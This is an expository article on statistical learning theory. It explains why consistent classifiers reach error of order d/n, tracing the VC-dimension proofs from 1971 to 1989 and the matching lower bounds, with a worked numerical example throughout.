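# Why learning theory promises error of order d/n, and why the promise fails for adversarial test distributions

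## The learning problem and what error of order d/n means

Statistical learning theory studies how many labelled examples a learning method needs before its predictions on new cases become reliable. Its central result concerns classifiers, which are rules that sort inputs into two kinds, such as spam and legitimate mail. Suppose a method searches a fixed collection of classifiers and returns one that labels all n training examples correctly. That classifier will mislabel roughly a fraction d/n of new cases from the same source, where d, the VC dimension, is a whole number that measures how flexible the collection is. With d = 10 and n = 10,000, it will mislabel about one new case in a thousand.

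The VC dimension is named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who introduced it in work published in 1971. Most researchers now state the result in the framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The result assumes that training cases and new cases come from the same source. If an adversary picks the new cases, the d/n rate no longer follows, and the guarantees proved for that setting are weaker or require something extra, such as allowing the learner to abstain.

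### Inputs, labels and errors

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces the problem with papayas. A newcomer to an island wants to predict from a papaya's colour and softness whether it will taste good, and he has already tasted a few. Each input is a pair of numbers describing a papaya's colour and softness, and its label is positive (tasty) or negative (not tasty). The target f is the true labelling rule. The probability distribution P describes how often each kind of papaya turns up at the market. The newcomer knows neither f nor P and has only the training set, which consists of n inputs drawn independently from P and their correct labels.

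A classifier h is any rule that gives every input a label. Its error region is the set of inputs on which it disagrees with f, and its error rate is the probability that a fresh draw from P lands in that region:

er_P(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)], for a random input x from P.

The error region depends only on h and f, but the error rate also depends on how much probability P puts on that region, which is why it has a subscript. The same classifier can therefore have a tiny error rate under one distribution and a very large one under another.

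A perfect score on the training set does not show that a classifier will do well on new examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a classifier that predicts whether a papaya is tasty by memorizing the training set. It returns the stored label for any papaya in the training set and "not tasty" for every other papaya. If papayas are distributed uniformly over a region of colours and softnesses, and those in half of that region are tasty, this classifier makes no training errors but has an error rate of 1/2, however large n is.

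The usual remedy is to fix a concept class C before looking at the data and consider only classifiers in it. For the papayas, C might contain all rules of the form "tasty if the colour lies between these two values and the softness between those two", which are rectangles in the plane. In the realizable case, the target f belongs to C, so C contains at least one consistent classifier, meaning one that labels every training example correctly, and usually many. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) returns a member of C with the fewest training errors, which in the realizable case can be any consistent classifier in C. The guarantees below hold however ERM breaks ties, even if it picks the worst consistent classifier.

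No method can do well on every possible training set. By bad luck all the papayas in the sample might taste awful on an island where most are good. So the PAC guarantee has two tolerances. Given ε and δ, the learner must return a classifier h with

er_P(h) ≤ ε, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set.

The sample complexity of C is the smallest n that makes this possible, as a function of ε and δ. A guarantee can also bound the expected error, averaged over training sets. *Majority-of-Three* (2024), a paper on simple learning methods with optimal error, distinguishes the two kinds of guarantee. A bound on the average is easier to state but does not show how large the error can be for an unlucky training set.

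### Shattering and the VC dimension

The VC dimension measures the flexibility of C. It is a better measure than the number of classifiers in C, which is infinite for most interesting classes. C shatters a set of m inputs if, for each of the 2^m ways to label them positive or negative, some classifier in C produces those labels. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that C shatters, and it is infinite if C shatters sets of every size.

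The simplest case is a threshold classifier on a line, which labels every number below some cut-off positive and the rest negative. A single number can get either label, depending on whether the cut-off is above or below it. But no cut-off labels the smaller of two numbers negative and the larger one positive, so d = 1.

An interval classifier labels a number positive if it lies between two end points. Intervals can produce all four labellings of two numbers, but they cannot label the outer two of three numbers positive and the middle one negative, so d = 2.

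A halfspace labels the points on one side of a flat boundary positive and the rest negative. In the plane the boundary is a line, and lines can label three points in all eight ways if the points are not collinear. No four points in the plane allow all sixteen labellings, so d = 3. Halfspaces can't shatter three collinear points, but this doesn't lower d, because C only has to shatter some set of size d. With k coordinates, d is k + 1, or k if every boundary has to pass through the origin.

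In these examples d equals the number of adjustable parameters, but this isn't true in general. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a class of sine waves whose only parameter is frequency. Its VC dimension is infinite because a fast enough wave can fit any labels on suitably placed points. A finite class C has d at most log₂|C|, and often far less.

### A running example

Suppose C contains every classifier that labels at most 10 of 2,000 inputs positive and the rest negative. The VC dimension of C is 10. Its classifiers can produce all 1,024 labellings of any 10 inputs, since no such labelling needs more than 10 positives, but no classifier in C can label 11 inputs positive.

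Let the target label every input negative. It marks nothing, so it belongs to C and the case is realizable. Let P be uniform, so that each input has probability 1/2,000, and let n = 10,000. The training set then contains 10,000 draws, with many repeats, all labeled negative. A classifier is consistent if it marks only inputs that do not appear in the training set.

Each mark is a mistake and adds 1/2,000, or 0.05%, to a classifier's error rate under P. An error rate of d/n = 10/10,000 = 0.1% therefore corresponds to two marks, while the worst classifiers in C have ten, for an error rate of 0.5%. In *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024) use a similar class, whose classifiers each single out exactly d points of a finite set, with a constant target. They remark that existing proofs of lower bounds routinely use that class.

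### The fundamental theorem

The fundamental theorem of statistical learning, as Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give it, has a qualitative and a quantitative part. The qualitative part is a list of six equivalent conditions on a class C. Three of them matter most here:

- C has finite VC dimension.
- C is PAC learnable: some method meets the guarantee above for every ε and δ, once n is large enough.
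- Every ERM rule is a successful PAC learner for C.

Surprisingly, if any method can learn C, then so can the simple method of returning any classifier in C that agrees with the training data. A class that shatters arbitrarily large sets cannot be learned, because the labels of the training inputs in a shattered set do not constrain the labels of the other inputs in it.

The quantitative part gives the sample complexity. In the realizable case, with absolute constants c₁ and c₂ that do not depend on C,

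c₁ · (d + ln(1/δ))/ε ≤ sample complexity ≤ c₂ · (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε.

This answers the question "how many examples for error ε?". To ask instead "what error after n examples?", fix n and solve for ε. The left-hand side gives at once

ε of order (d + ln(1/δ))/n,

where "of order" means up to a constant factor. No learner can guarantee a smaller error for all P and f. The right-hand side takes one more step, because ε also appears inside the logarithm. But ε cannot be smaller than order d/n, so ln(1/ε) is at most about ln(n/d), and substituting this gives

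ε of order (d ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ))/n.

Hanneke and colleagues state the classical guarantee for ERM in this form. "Error of order d/n" is shorthand for both expressions without the confidence term and the logarithm.

The shorthand d/n, which is 0.1% in the running example, leaves out a confidence term, a logarithm and constants. With δ = 5%, the term ln(1/δ) is about 3, so d + ln(1/δ) is 13 and the smaller expression comes to 0.13%. Lowering the failure probability to one in a million raises the 3 to about 14 and the expression to 0.24%. The logarithm adds more. With δ back at 5%, ln(n/d) = ln(1,000) is about 6.9, which takes the larger expression to 0.72%, even without the constants. That already exceeds 0.5%, the worst error rate of any classifier in C under the uniform P. The bound can be this loose in a particular case because it has to hold for every P and every f. Researchers took decades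 to settle whether the logarithm is needed at all.

For thresholds one can see directly where the 1/n comes from. On each side of the true cut-off, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David mark off a strip that has probability ε under P. If at least one training example lands in each strip, then every consistent cut-off lies within the strips, and its error rate is at most ε. All n examples miss a given strip with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). So the chance that either strip stays empty is at most 2e^(−εn), and setting this equal to δ gives

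ε = ln(2/δ)/n.

With 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, that is 0.037%. Rectangles in the plane with sides parallel to the axes have d = 4, and the learner has to locate four edges. The same reasoning gives a bound of 4 ln(4/δ)/n for the learner that returns the smallest rectangle around the positive examples. The bound is larger for a more flexible class because there are more places where mistakes have to be ruled out using the training set.

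If error is of order d/n, doubling the number of examples n halves the error, and a class with twice the VC dimension d needs twice as many examples to reach the same error. When n is not much larger than d, the bound is useless because it allows an error rate near 1.

### When no classifier in C is perfect

Often f does not belong to C, or the features do not determine the label at all: two papayas of the same colour and softness may taste different. The field calls this the agnostic case. The learner can then only hope to come close to the best classifier in C, whose error rate we may call τ. The relevant quantity is the excess error, the amount by which the learner's error rate exceeds τ. The sample complexity becomes of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², and solving for ε gives an excess error of order

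√((d + ln(1/δ))/n), or √(d/n) for short.

With d = 10 and n = 10,000, this is about 3.2%, against 0.1% in the realizable case. Halving the 3.2% requires four times as many examples. *Lecture 6* (Wu, 2019), a set of course notes, gives only this slower rate under the unqualified heading of PAC learning, so readers may need to check which case a statement of the theorem covers.

The difference arises because a single mistake rules out a classifier in the realizable case but not in the agnostic case, where even the best classifier makes mistakes. The agnostic learner has to count mistakes to tell, for example, an error rate of 30% from one of 31%. Over 10,000 examples, the observed frequency of a 30% event typically deviates from 30% by about half a percentage point, and this deviation shrinks only like 1/√n.

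The transition between the two cases is gradual. Hanneke and colleagues bound the excess error of ERM by a term of order √(τd/n) plus the realizable bound, ignoring logarithms and the confidence term. At τ = 0 the square-root term vanishes. At τ = 1%, with the same d and n, it is about 0.3%, a tenth of the general agnostic figure.

A fixed target outside C does not always force the slower rate. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, study the case where a fixed function, not necessarily in C, determines every label. The rate depends on the diameter of C, the largest number of inputs on which two of its classifiers disagree. If the diameter is finite, order 1/ε examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on C. If it is infinite, as it is for thresholds on the real line, the learner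 needs at least order 1/ε². The class in the running example has diameter 20, since two sets of at most 10 marks differ in at most 20 places, so a target with an eleventh mark would not force the slower rate.

### What the theorem quantifies over

The realizable guarantee holds for every distribution P and every target f in C, and the same sample size works for all of them. The learner does not need to know P, which may be concentrated on a few inputs, spread thinly over millions, or chosen by an adversary who knows the learning method. Researchers therefore call the result distribution-free.

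The guarantee holds for any distribution P, but the training inputs must come from the same P that defines the error rate er_P(h). An exercise in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's book relaxes this condition for finite classes. If the training inputs are independent but each comes from its own distribution, a consistent classifier still has low error with high probability, provided the error is measured under the average of those distributions. The test distribution must therefore still match the mixture that produced the training inputs.

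Let the test inputs have distribution Q. The classical theorem assumes P = Q. If Q differs from P but the labelling rule stays the same, the change is called covariate shift. The theorem then gives no bound on er_Q(h), even though f still belongs to C and h still fits every training example. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) reports that there was previously no nontrivial guarantee for arbitrary P and Q, even for a class as simple as intervals on the line.

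## 1971 to 1989: the proof that consistent classifiers reach nearly d/n

According to Bernoulli's theorem, the frequency of an event in a long run of independent trials comes close to its probability. A learner that searches a concept class C needs this to hold for many events at once, because each classifier in C has its own event, that it mislabels the input, and the learner estimates all their probabilities from the same sample. With enough events, some frequency may be far from its probability by chance alone. The proof began with Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), who found conditions under which all the frequencies converge together, in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*. They had drafted these results in July 1966 and announced them in 1968. In 1974 they published a book on pattern recognition, to which they applied the theory.

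Valiant, who came to the subject from computer science, took computing time into account in his PAC model of 1984. He illustrated the model with algorithms for classes of Boolean functions, whose inputs are lists of yes/no values. In 1989 Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues brought the two lines of work together in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*. They first set computing time aside and proved that learnability is equivalent to finite VC dimension. For the upper bound they adapted the 1971 proof, with simplifications due to Haussler and Welzl, and sharpened the bound by considering only classifiers with no training errors. Kulkarni called their theorem a fundamental result that same year, in *On Metric Entropy, Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension, and Learnability for a Class of Distributions* (1989).

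### Finite classes

Suppose first that C contains finitely many classifiers. Take one classifier h whose error rate exceeds ε, and fix it before drawing any data. A random input from P falls outside its error region with probability less than 1 − ε. The n training inputs are independent, so h labels all of them correctly with probability less than

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εn).

This doesn't yet bound the error of the classifier the learner returns, because the learner chooses that classifier after seeing the data and because it fits them. If there are enough bad classifiers, one may well fit by luck.

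The union bound takes care of this. It is the elementary fact that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. C contains at most |C| classifiers with error above ε, so the probability that any of them is consistent is at most |C|e^(−εn). If none of them is, every consistent classifier has error at most ε, and it no longer matters which one the learner returns. Setting |C|e^(−εn) equal to δ and solving for ε gives

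ε = (ln|C| + ln(1/δ))/n.

The guaranteed error depends on the number of classifiers only through its logarithm, so a class can be enormous and still learnable. In the running example, C contains about 2.8 × 10²⁶ classifiers, nearly all of them with ten marks. A classifier with ten marks has an error rate of 0.5% and fits all 10,000 examples with probability 0.995^10,000, or about 1.7 × 10⁻²². Multiplying by |C| gives about 47,000, which is useless as an upper bound on a probability because it exceeds 1. The bound becomes useful at a slightly higher error rate. Since ln|C| is about 60.9, the formula with δ = 5% guarantees an error of at most (60.9 + 3.0)/10,000, or 0.64%.

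The union bound is often loose. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David picture all possible training sets as points in a disc. Each bad classifier has a small oval of training sets on which it makes no errors, and the union bound adds the areas of the ovals as though they never overlapped. In the running example the ovals overlap heavily, because two classifiers that share nine of their ten marks fit almost the same training sets.

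### Why zero errors give 1/n

The 1/n comes from the exponent −εn, which is linear in ε. It is linear because the bound is on the probability that a bad classifier makes no mistakes at all, and each example gives it another independent chance of at least ε to make one.

When the error rate p is not zero, the learner has to estimate it by counting mistakes, and the observed rate varies by about √(p(1 − p)/n). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool, bounds the probability that the observed rate is off by more than ε by 2e^(−2ε²n). The exponent now contains ε², and for small ε that makes it far smaller. The same union bound then gives

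ε = √((ln|C| + ln(2/δ))/(2n)),

which is 5.7% in the running example, where the argument for consistent classifiers gave 0.64%.

No method avoids the square root in general. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove this with a single input whose label is random, positive with probability either (1 + ε)/2 or (1 − ε)/2. The learner has to guess which, and a wrong guess gives an excess error of ε. With ε = 1%, the learner must tell a coin that lands heads 50.5% of the time from one that lands heads 49.5% of the time. By their bound, any method needs about 8,000 examples to do this with 95% probability. In the realizable case, 300 examples are enough to detect, with about the same confidence, a classifier whose error rate is 1%, because the chance that it gets all 300 right is 0.99^300, just under 5%.

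The transition between the two rates is gradual because the spread √(p(1 − p)/n) shrinks as p approaches zero. Vapnik used this to bound the deviation divided by a power of the true rate, such as its square root. Blumer and colleagues cite his bound for classifiers with few training errors.

### Counting labellings instead of classifiers

Intervals, rectangles and halfspaces form infinite classes, so the bound |C|e^(−εn) is infinite for them. A direct argument using strips near the boundary works for thresholds and rectangles, but Blumer and colleagues remark that it is unclear how to extend it even to circles, half-planes or tilted rectangles. A general proof needs a way to reduce the infinite class to a finite one.

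The proof relies on the fact that even an infinite class can produce only finitely many labellings of any m inputs. The growth function Π_C(m) is the largest number of labellings that C produces on any m inputs. In Vapnik and Chervonenkis's first example, thresholds on the line produce m + 1 labellings of m numbers, one for each place where the cut-off can fall. In their second, C consists of all open subsets of the interval from 0 to 1 and produces all 2^m possible labellings. Intervals on the line produce m(m + 1)/2 + 1, so they can label ten numbers in 56 of the 1,024 possible ways.

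In these terms, d is the largest m for which Π_C(m) = 2^m. One might expect the growth function to fall only slightly below 2^m after that. In fact Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that it either equals 2^m for every m or never exceeds a fixed power of m plus one. No class has a growth function of order 2^√m, for example. Their exponent was d + 1, one more than necessary. The sharp version is called the Sauer–Shelah lemma, after Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah, who both published it in 1972. For m ≥ d ≥ 1,

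Π_C(m) ≤ (m choose 0) + (m choose 1) + … + (m choose d) ≤ (em/d)^d,

where e = 2.718….

The proof sets one input x aside and proceeds by induction on m. Each labelling of the other m − 1 inputs extends to x either in one way or in both. The number of labellings of all m inputs is therefore the number of labellings of the m − 1 inputs, plus the number of those that extend both ways. The labellings of the m − 1 inputs have VC dimension at most d, like C itself. The ones that extend both ways have VC dimension at most d − 1: if they shattered a set of d inputs, C would shatter that set together with x, and this makes d + 1. Writing Φ_d(m) for the cap, the induction needs

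Φ_d(m) = Φ_d(m − 1) + Φ_(d−1)(m − 1).

This is the addition rule of Pascal's triangle, and the sum of binomial coefficients above obeys it.

The lemma involves no probability and holds for any m inputs, whoever chose them. It is also tight, because on m distinct inputs the class in the running example produces exactly the labellings with at most ten positives, and their number is the sum of binomial coefficients with d = 10. For m = 20,000 and d = 10, the simpler cap (em/d)^d is about 2.3 × 10³⁷, compared with about 10^6,020 conceivable labellings of 20,000 inputs.

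### The ghost sample

Replacing |C| with Π_C(n) in the union bound is not enough, because all consistent classifiers label the training inputs correctly and differ only on other inputs. Counting labellings of the training inputs therefore cannot distinguish a consistent classifier with a low error rate from one with a high error rate.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis got around this by replacing the error rate, which depends on the whole of P, with a count of mistakes on a second sample of n inputs from P. Nobody actually draws the second sample. It exists only in the proof, and researchers call it the ghost sample. Consider two events:

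- A: some consistent classifier in C has an error rate above ε.
- B: some classifier in C makes no mistakes on the training sample and at least εn/2 mistakes on the ghost sample.

A is the failure that the theorem has to rule out. B is easier to handle because it concerns only 2n inputs. As long as n ≥ 2/ε, the two are related by

Pr(A) ≤ 2 Pr(B).

To see why, suppose A happens and we pick one of the offending classifiers using only the training sample, so that the ghost inputs are independent of the choice. Each ghost input lands in the classifier's error region with probability above ε, so the expected number of ghost mistakes is more than εn. The actual number is at least εn/2 with probability above 1/2, so B happens in more than half of the cases in which A does. Blumer and colleagues prove this probability bound with Chebyshev's inequality when n is at least 8/ε, and by checking cases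 with the binomial formula when n is smaller.

The factor 2 is larger than necessary. With ε = 2.6% and n = 10,000, the expected number of ghost mistakes is 260, with a standard deviation of about 16, so a count below 130 is practically impossible. The excess hardly matters, because the factor ends up inside a logarithm and adds only 0.02 percentage points to the final bound in the running example.

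### The swap

In event B, a classifier makes a substantial number of mistakes on the 2n inputs, all of them in the ghost half. This is unlikely if both halves come from the same source, and the next step is to measure how unlikely.

Put the training inputs and the ghost inputs into one pool of 2n. Shuffle the pool at random, and deal the first n inputs to the training sample and the other n to the ghost sample. The shuffle leaves the probability of B unchanged, because independent draws from P are exchangeable: their joint distribution stays the same when they are reordered. Now hold the pool fixed, so that the only randomness left is in the shuffle. Consider one classifier that errs on ℓ of the 2n inputs, where ℓ is at least εn/2. The first of these ℓ inputs lands in the ghost half with probability 1/2. Given that it does, the next one joins it with probability (n − 1)/(2n − 1), which is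 slightly less than 1/2, and so on. All ℓ land there with probability at most

2^(−ℓ) ≤ 2^(−εn/2).

Vapnik and Chervonenkis, and later Blumer and colleagues, average over all (2n)! orders of the pool. A common variant gives the same factor by pairing the i-th training input with the i-th ghost input and using a fair coin toss to decide whether to swap them, hence the name "swap".

With the pool fixed, the union bound becomes usable again. Two classifiers that label the pool identically make the same mistakes on it, however much they differ elsewhere, so it is enough to count each labelling once. There are at most Π_C(2n) of them. Therefore

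Pr(B) ≤ Π_C(2n) · 2^(−εn/2).

This inequality is somewhat useful by itself, because the second batch of inputs can be real. For k mistakes instead of εn/2, the bound is Π_C(2n) · 2^(−k). In the running example, with probability at least 95%, no consistent classifier makes more than 128 mistakes on a second batch of 10,000 inputs, a rate of about 1.3%. This argument uses neither the error rate er_P nor the factor 2.

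The swap step requires the training and test points to be exchangeable. Independent draws from a single P satisfy this, and so does a random split of a fixed collection of inputs into two halves. If someone picks the second batch after seeing the classifier, they can deliberately make all the mistakes fall there, and the factor 2^(−εn/2) no longer applies. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) accordingly includes independent draws from a single distribution in its definition of "distribution-free".

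### The bound of 1989

Combining the ghost sample, the swap and the Sauer–Shelah lemma with m = 2n gives

Pr(A) ≤ 2 · (2en/d)^d · 2^(−εn/2).

The condition n ≥ 2/ε drops out, because for smaller n the right-hand side exceeds 1 and the inequality is trivially true. The factor (2en/d)^d grows like a power of n while 2^(−εn/2) shrinks exponentially, so for any fixed ε the exponential eventually wins. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and taking logarithms to base 2 gives the explicit bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every consistent classifier h in C satisfies

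er_P(h) ≤ (2/n) · (d log₂(2en/d) + log₂(2/δ)).

Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, states the result in this form and derives it from the 1989 paper, noting that a theorem Vapnik published in 1982 implies a similar bound with slightly larger constants. Blumer and colleagues instead give a sufficient sample size, which is the larger of (4/ε) log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε). For halfspaces, they mention that the result covers linear programming and the perceptron algorithm, which cycles through the data until it finds a separating boundary.

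The theorem requires certain events in the proof to have well-defined probabilities. Blumer and colleagues give an example showing that the theorem can fail without this condition. Assuming the continuum hypothesis, one can arrange the numbers between 0 and 1 in an order in which each number has only countably many predecessors. Let C contain the classifiers that label everything from some point in this order onwards positive. These are thresholds in that order, so d = 1. Let P be uniform and let the target label everything negative. After any finite sample, the learner can label positive every number that comes later in the order than all the sampled ones. This classifier is consistent with the sample but right only on a countable set, which has probability zero, so its error rate is 1 however large n is. Blumer and colleagues add that virtually any class one might meet in machine learning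 satisfies the condition.

In the running example, with d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, log₂(2en/d) is about 12.4 and log₂(2/δ) about 5.3, so the bound is

(2/10,000) · (124.1 + 5.3) ≈ 2.6%.

This is 26 times d/n, which is 0.1%. The leading constant contributes a factor of 2 and the logarithm a factor of 12.4, while the confidence term adds about 0.1 percentage points. Such constants depend on how carefully one does each step. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David bound the swap more simply, as the chance of drawing n balls from a bag of 2n without getting a red one, and obtain e^(−εn/4) instead of 2^(−εn/2). With that factor, the bound in the same example rises to 3.6%.

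The result is also four times as large as the 0.64% from plain counting. Most of the difference comes from the swap, whose exponent is only about a third as large as the εn in the argument for finite classes. The rest comes from the Sauer–Shelah cap, which allows for 20,000 distinct inputs where the example has only 2,000. Counting would remain better here until there were about 600 billion possible inputs.

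For other finite classes, counting the classifiers gives a much weaker bound than using the VC dimension. One example from Blumer and colleagues is the class of halfspaces on k yes/no features. There are at least 2^(k(k−1)/2) of these, so ln|C| grows like k², but the VC dimension is at most k + 1. With 1,000 features and a million examples, counting cannot guarantee an error below about 35%, while the VC bound gives 2.5%.

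The gain over 1971 is larger still. The main inequality of Vapnik and Chervonenkis bounds the probability that any frequency in the class differs from its probability by more than ε:

4 · Π_C(2n) · e^(−ε²n/8).

The proof uses the same ghost sample and shuffle, but it compares two frequencies, while the later proof compares one frequency with zero, so ε appears squared. Even with the sharper Sauer–Shelah cap, the bound gives only 27% in the running example. But it applies to classifiers with any number of training errors, and Blumer and colleagues recommend this kind of bound when the data are noisy or the target lies outside C.

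The explicit 1989 bound would fall to 0.1% only if n rose from 10,000 to about 360,000. Part of that increase may reflect a weakness of the proof rather than a real need for data. In *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues proved a lower bound within one logarithmic factor of the upper bound.

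## 1989 to 2007: the matching lower bound and the logarithm that remains

In the running example, the 1989 bound guarantees an error of at most 2.6%, while d/n is 0.1%. A different learner might close this gap, but Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved in 1989 that no learner can guarantee an error below a constant times d/n. A better proof could lower the bound for all consistent classifiers only as far as order d ln(n/d)/n, because Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth showed that some of them have an error of that order.

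### Why no learner beats order d/n on every distribution

Take d inputs that C shatters. Give d − 1 of them probability 1/n each and put the remaining probability on the last one. Then toss a fair coin for the label of each of those d − 1 inputs. Since C shatters the set, for every outcome of the tosses some classifier in C produces those labels, so the case stays realizable.

All n training examples miss a given light input with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is about 1/e, or 37%. Nothing in the training set then reveals how that coin fell, so the learner mislabels the input with probability 1/2, whatever method it uses. Each such mistake adds 1/n to the error rate. Since (1 − 1/n)ⁿ is at least (1/e)(1 − 1/n), the expected error is at least

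(d − 1) · (1/e)(1 − 1/n) · (1/2) · (1/n) = ((d − 1)/(2en)) · (1 − 1/n).

This is an average over the coin tosses, so at least one outcome, which is a fixed target in C, gives an error no smaller than the average. Antos and Lugosi (1997) remark in *Strong minimax lower bounds for learning* that essentially every lower bound of this kind they know of uses this same step.

With d = 10 and n = 10,000, on average about 3.3 of the nine light inputs are missing from the training set, and the learner mislabels about 1.7 of them. The expected error is 0.017%, a sixth of d/n. The expected error is largest when each light input has probability of about 1/n, because more probable inputs would nearly all appear in the training set and mistakes on less probable ones would add little to the error.

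The lower bound holds even if the learner has unlimited computing time and may return a classifier outside C. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth found a learner whose expected error is at most d/n for every P and every f in C, so the best possible guarantee on the expected error is known to within a factor of about six.

A PAC guarantee limits the probability of a large error, so a lower bound on the average error is not enough to refute it. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues give the d − 1 light inputs a total probability of 8ε and give the learner (d − 1)/(32ε) examples. On average, (d − 1)/4 of these examples are light inputs. With probability at least 8%, fewer than (d − 1)/2 are, which leaves at least half of the light inputs unseen. The learner mislabels half of the unseen inputs on average, so its average error in this case is at least 2ε. If the learner labels the heavy input correctly, its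 error is at most 8ε, so the error must exceed ε at least one time in seven for the average to reach 2ε. Multiplying one seventh by 8% gives an overall probability of slightly more than 1%. Therefore, no learner can guarantee an error of at most ε with 99% confidence from (d − 1)/(32ε) examples.

Before this result, the best lower bound on the number of examples was of order d + ln(1/δ)/ε, whose d term does not grow as ε shrinks. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues did not seriously try to optimize the constant 32, and Devroye and Lugosi (1995) improved it to 12.

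Arunachalam and de Wolf (2016) give a shorter argument, based on information, in *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms*. They assign the light inputs a total probability of 4ε. To reach error ε, a learner must correctly label at least three quarters of these inputs, which requires order d bits of information. An example provides information only if it is a light input, so each example provides at most order ε bits on average. The learner therefore needs order d/ε examples.

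### The confidence term

The term ln(1/δ)/n has a separate cause, which an example with two inputs shows. Suppose two classifiers in C agree on the input u, which has probability 1 − ε, and disagree on the input v, which has probability ε. The training set consists of n copies of u with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The learner then returns the same classifier whichever of the two is the target, so for one of them it mislabels v and has an error of ε. The probability of this failure is at most δ only if n is at least about ln(1/δ)/ε. Blumer and colleagues published this lower bound on n as ((1 − ε)/ε) · ln(1/δ), for ε below 1/2.

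For n = 10,000, this gives an error of 0.03% at a failure probability δ of 5%, and 0.14% at a δ of one in a million. The first figure is already more than the 0.017% from the argument with light inputs. In his paper on optimal sample complexity, Hanneke combines the two results. For ε up to 1/8 and δ up to 1/100, every learner needs at least the larger of (d − 1)/(32ε) and ((1 − ε)/ε) · ln(1/δ) examples. Up to a constant factor, this is the lower bound in the fundamental theorem.

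### How a consistent classifier loses a logarithm

In the running example, where every positive mark is a mistake, a training set of 10,000 examples misses any given one of the 2,000 inputs with probability (1 − 1/2,000)^10,000, or 0.67%, so it misses about 13.5 inputs on average. More than 85% of training sets miss at least ten. A classifier that marks ten unseen inputs as positive is consistent with the training set and has an error rate of 0.5%, which is the highest of any classifier in C and five times d/n.

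This happens even when the learner breaks ties at random. With 13 unseen inputs, 8,100 classifiers in C are consistent, and picking one at random gives 6.4 marks on average, for an error of 0.32%. A learner that always picks the consistent classifier with the fewest marks makes none and has zero error here.

The logarithm comes from the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to see all N equally likely items. The last few items take the longest to find. In the running example, seeing all 2,000 inputs takes about 16,400 draws on average, and seeing all but ten takes about 10,500. When ten are missing, each draw has a 0.5% chance of being one of them, so the next new input takes 200 draws on average. That 0.5% is also the error rate of the classifier that marks those ten inputs.

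For general n and d, let P be uniform on N inputs, and let C contain every classifier with at most d marks. The expected number of unseen inputs is about N · e^(−n/N). An adversary wants N small, so that each mark costs a lot, but large enough that at least d inputs go unseen. Choose

N = 2n/ln(n/d).

Then e^(−n/N) equals √(d/n), and a little calculus shows that the expected number of unseen inputs, N√(d/n), is at least 2.7d for every n > d. A consistent classifier can thus typically mark d unseen inputs, with error

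d/N = d ln(n/d)/(2n).

With d = 10 and n = 10,000, this choice of N is about 2,900 and the error is 0.35%. The running example gives a larger error because it uses only 2,000 inputs. That number can't be reduced much further, since with 1,900 inputs the expected number of unseen inputs falls below ten.

Ehrenfeucht and colleagues credit Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth with the first proof that, for every d, some class of VC dimension d has a consistent learner that needs order (d/ε) ln(1/ε) examples. *A New PAC Bound for Intersection-Closed Concept Classes* (Auer and Ortner, 2007) gives the construction with at most d marks, in which the learner always returns a largest consistent set of marks. For consistent classifiers in general, therefore, only the constants in the 1989 upper bound can be improved.

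Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026) note in *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* that for some classes no choice among consistent classifiers avoids the logarithm. Suppose, in a variant of the running example, that C contains the classifiers that mark exactly ten of 2,010 inputs. Draw the target at random from C, and let P be uniform on the 2,000 inputs that the target does not mark. After 10,000 examples, all negative, about 23.5 inputs are unseen, including the target's ten. A learner restricted to C has to mark ten of these and cannot tell them apart. On average it gets between five and six wrong, for an error of about 0.28%. A learner that could go outside C would mark nothing and have no error under P. Later learners also go outside C, by taking a vote among several consistent classifiers, and they remove the logarithm for every class.

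### When consistent classifiers avoid the logarithm

For some finite classes, counting the classifiers is enough to match the lower bound. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues give the example of conjunctions on k yes/no features, such as "contains an attachment and does not come from a known sender". Each feature can be required, forbidden or ignored, so there are 3^k conjunctions, and ln|C| is about 1.1k. The VC dimension d is at least k, so the counting bound (ln|C| + ln(1/δ))/n is of order (d + ln(1/δ))/n, the same as the lower bound. For ten features, 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, it guarantees an error of at most 0.14% for every consistent conjunction.

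A general criterion came from Hanneke (2015), in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms*. It uses the star number s of a class, a quantity that Hanneke and Yang had introduced. This is the largest number of inputs x₁, …, x_s for which C contains a classifier h₀ and, for each i, a classifier that differs from h₀ on xᵢ and on none of the other inputs in the list. In the running example s = 2,000: h₀ marks nothing, and for each input C contains a classifier that marks only that one. With probability at least 1 − δ, every consistent classifier has an error of order at most

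(d ln(min{s, n}/d) + ln(1/δ))/n.

If s is finite, the logarithm stops growing once n exceeds s. If s is infinite, an adversary can make h₀ the target and spread P over more and more of these inputs as n grows. Whenever the training set misses one of them, the classifier that differs from h₀ only on that input is still consistent. The worst consistent classifier therefore has error of order at least ln(n)/n, by the coupon-collector argument. So for a fixed class, all consistent classifiers reach a rate of order 1/n under every P exactly when s is finite.

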